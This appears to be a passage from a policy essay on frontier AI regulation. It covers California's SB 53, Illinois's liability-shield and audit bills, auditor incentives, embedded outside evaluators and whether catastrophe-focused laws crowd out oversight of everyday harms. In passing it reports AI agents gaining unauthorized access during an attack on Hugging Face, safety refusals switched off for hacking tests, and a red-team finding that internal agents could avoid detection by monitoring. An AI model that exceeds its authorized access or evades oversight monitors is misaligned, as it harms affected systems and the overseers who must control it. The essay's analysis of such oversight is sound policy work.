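The critic is right about whether a company has done what the law requires, but the required act may not protect anyone, and nobody yet has a reliable list of acts that protect against catastrophic risk. Suppose that in 2023 a legislature had required every public chatbot to refuse to help with hacking. OpenAI could have obeyed this precise rule and still had the same accident, because the danger came from an internal test that the rule would not have covered. KQED reports that OpenAI had deliberately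 switched off those refusals to test how well its models could hack.

One advantage of a framework is that its author can revise it as the danger changes. Publishing it also gives outsiders something to check. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a commitment only because OpenAI had written it down. Environmental programmes worked better when companies expected scrutiny, and the few frontier developers attract far more scrutiny than thousands of employers did in the 1970s.

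But the best-documented failure of SB 53 so far happened because the incident fell outside the law's definition, not because the law was vague. Its reporting deadline is exact. New York City's hiring law failed in a similar way. Legislators can fix this without solving the science of AI risk. For example, they could require a report within 72 hours whenever a model gains unauthorized access to a computer system, whether or not the developer was running a test. Catastrophic-risk rules can therefore be precise too, at least when they cover events the regulator can recognize.

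A legislature could handle the parts that must stay vague by borrowing a rule from contract law, where courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it. If California had done this, OpenAI would have had a reason to settle the meaning of its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Developers might respond by promising less, so the rule would also need minimum standards.

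### The Illinois liability shield

Illinois bill SB 3444 would have rewarded frontier developers for publishing a safety plan by protecting them from liability for catastrophic harm caused by their models. The protection would have covered death or serious injury to 100 or more people and property damage of more than $1 billion, even if someone had used the model to make a biological or nuclear weapon. A developer would have lost this protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that the bill had no means of enforcing the plan.

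OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Law professors Anat Lior and Gabriel Weil also criticized it. Lior pointed out that the law on highly dangerous activities typically makes a company pay for the harm regardless of its state of mind, so requiring intent or recklessness is unusually lenient. Weil said developers would get nearly complete protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

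SB 3444 would have gone further than the defence that the Supreme Court created in *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, which requires reasonable care. Under the bill, a developer that had been merely careless could have published a poor plan and kept its protection. A catastrophic-risk bill would therefore have written symbolic compliance into the law, with no consumer rule involved.

Anthropic backed another bill, SB 3261, which combined child-safety rules with catastrophic-risk rules. It would have required developers to publish a plan covering both public safety and child protection, and created a reporting system to inform legislators and the public about catastrophic-risk incidents. It would also have made a developer liable if its model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

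Combining child safety and catastrophic risk in one bill makes it harder to trade one for the other. Parents who wanted SB 3261's protections for children would have had a reason to defend its reporting system, and opponents of the reporting system would have had to vote against those protections too. But a dispute over either half can defeat the whole bill. An agency enforcing both halves might also spend most of its time on child-safety complaints, as OSHA did on injuries.

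Illinois eventually passed SB 315, which covers only catastrophic risk. OpenAI changed its position and supported that law, which imposes penalties and audits and contains no comparable shield. An OpenAI official had told a Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction. Whether OpenAI was persuaded or simply saw that SB 3444 would fail, the episode shows that a developer's support for a "safety" bill is a poor guide to the bill's strength.

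### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside audit is the obvious remedy when a developer has a framework but does not follow it. Under SB 315, the auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses the developer's internal controls and reports any material deviation from the law's requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

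The developer still hires and pays the auditor, however, and an auditor who reports bad news may not get next year's contract. The economist Esther Duflo and three co-authors studied this problem among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions for the regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One kept the existing system, and for the other they made four changes:

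- They assigned auditors at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met a standard. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction among the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of regulatory action.

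This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can determine whether an audit is symbolic. Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment achieved alone. The audits also worked because the regulator could compare the readings with a legal limit and punish factories that exceeded it.

Illinois could copy part of the scheme cheaply, because it will already be collecting fees from large developers to administer SB 315 and could pay auditors from the same kind of fund. Assigning auditors at random would be harder if, as Latham & Watkins expects, few firms qualify at first. The state could also repeat measurements by asking a second team to rerun a sample of the tests that the developer and the first auditor relied on.

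Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape SB 315, told Dougherty that auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework. A company could therefore pass a truthful audit and still release a dangerous model. This is means-ends decoupling, and better incentives for auditors won't fix it. TechNet, a trade group, raised the opposite concern, that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. Both concerns arise because there is no agreed standard for a safe model.

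### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have begun to admit outside evaluators without waiting for 2028. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, investigate what its agents had done. Mission Local reports that the investigation covered only 18 days in June and July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

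Another visit led OpenAI to change its monitoring. Two researchers, one from each nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported several ways for an agent to avoid detection. It also found that when the testing began, nobody was monitoring runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. It already had a strong reason to improve after the attack in July, but the researchers identified specific gaps that a published framework would not have revealed.

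Longer arrangements followed. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

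Unlike a bank examiner, who works for the government and can't be dismissed by the bank, an AI evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, which can decline to renew the evaluator's access or narrow the next agreement. Still, six people with an employee's view of a company will probably learn more than an auditor who isn't allowed to take notes. The best arrangement would give evaluators that level of access but have someone other than the developer appoint them.

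### Disclosure and the power to stop a model

None of the three state laws lets an official block a model because it is too dangerous. A developer could publish an alarming risk assessment, describe its weak safeguards honestly and release the model anyway. The laws restrain the developer only indirectly, for example through public embarrassment.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a source of evidence because acting too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the law producing evidence. In SB 53's first year, the public learned about the most important incident from the victim, the developer's own account and outside researchers, and then from a state investigation under other laws. Developers also send the state confidential risk summaries, so officials may have learned something that outsiders can't see.

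Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, said that California could have started working on mandatory audits earlier. Both supported the bill, so they have an interest in saying it would have helped, but Calvin's point about audits is plausible. The shutdown switch that the bill also required would have done less, because OpenAI could not have used it to stop an attack it didn't know about. According to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

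Several federal proposals would go beyond disclosure by letting the government suspend or block a dangerous model. Developers would find it harder to comply through documents alone, because an official could reject them. The power could still become symbolic if the official relied on the developer's tests and had no staff to repeat them. With a suspension power, the government must also find the danger and act in time, whereas the 1962 drug law makes a company wait for the regulator's approval before selling a drug.

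Premise 5 is therefore weak for a law that requires only disclosure. It is more plausible for a law with well-designed audits and minimum standards, and still more plausible for one that lets a competent agency stop a model, though neither the states nor the federal government has yet tried such a law on frontier AI. A narrow rule that displaced another law like SB 53 would do limited direct harm. The crowding-out argument is most convincing when the displaced law would have been much stronger than anything now in effect.

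A weak frontier law is also more likely than a chatbot law to get in the way of a strong frontier law. When Mission Local asked about the veto of SB 1047, Newsom's spokesperson replied that the question ignored his signing of SB 53. That reply is closer to symbolic reassurance than anything politicians have said about SB 243. It also fits the climate experiments, in which a small policy reduced support for a large one only when both addressed the same problem. Yet SB 53 did not satisfy Newsom for long. Within weeks he signed the audit laws and asked for recommendations on kill switches.

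### When attention to catastrophe hides everyday harms

Attention to catastrophic risk could also crowd out oversight of everyday harms. In June 2026 Google proposed creating a regulator for frontier AI and leaving everyday harms mostly to existing law. Critics say this division hides those harms. In a reversal of premise 2, a company could cite its support for oversight of catastrophic risk as proof of responsibility while its products discriminated against borrowers or upset children.

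Newsom raised a related concern when he vetoed SB 1047. In a message quoted by KQED, he wrote that a law focused on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He was thinking partly of dangerous smaller models, but SB 53 could falsely reassure parents in the same way, because a developer can comply with it even if its chatbot repeatedly encourages suicide.

Google's division of labour has some merit. Existing law has been of some use, since families have won settlements over chatbots and the Attorney General's suit against OpenAI relies on laws that predate frontier AI. A regulator with a single task would also be less likely to neglect rare disasters, which is why Britain kept separate inspectors for major hazards. In Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not make people less concerned about immediate harms.

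But existing law mostly depends on people knowing that AI has hurt them. A grieving parent can read a chat log, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked her below other candidates, so she can't complain, and the harm stays hidden even if discrimination is illegal. Narrow rules such as New York City's hiring law are meant to make that harm visible, although that law has worked badly. The critics' case is therefore strongest for automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing, and weaker for chatbots.

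Catastrophic-risk laws can also preempt narrow rules. Davis Wright Tremaine reads SB 315 as prohibiting Illinois's local governments from regulating AI. The clause it quotes concerns frontier models, so courts may confine the ban to them. If they read it more broadly, Chicago could not pass its own version of New York City's hiring law. Congress could create the same problem nationally if it set up a frontier regulator and overrode state AI laws in general. A bill based on Google's plan could avoid this by expressly preserving state laws on hiring, credit and housing, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did for child protection.
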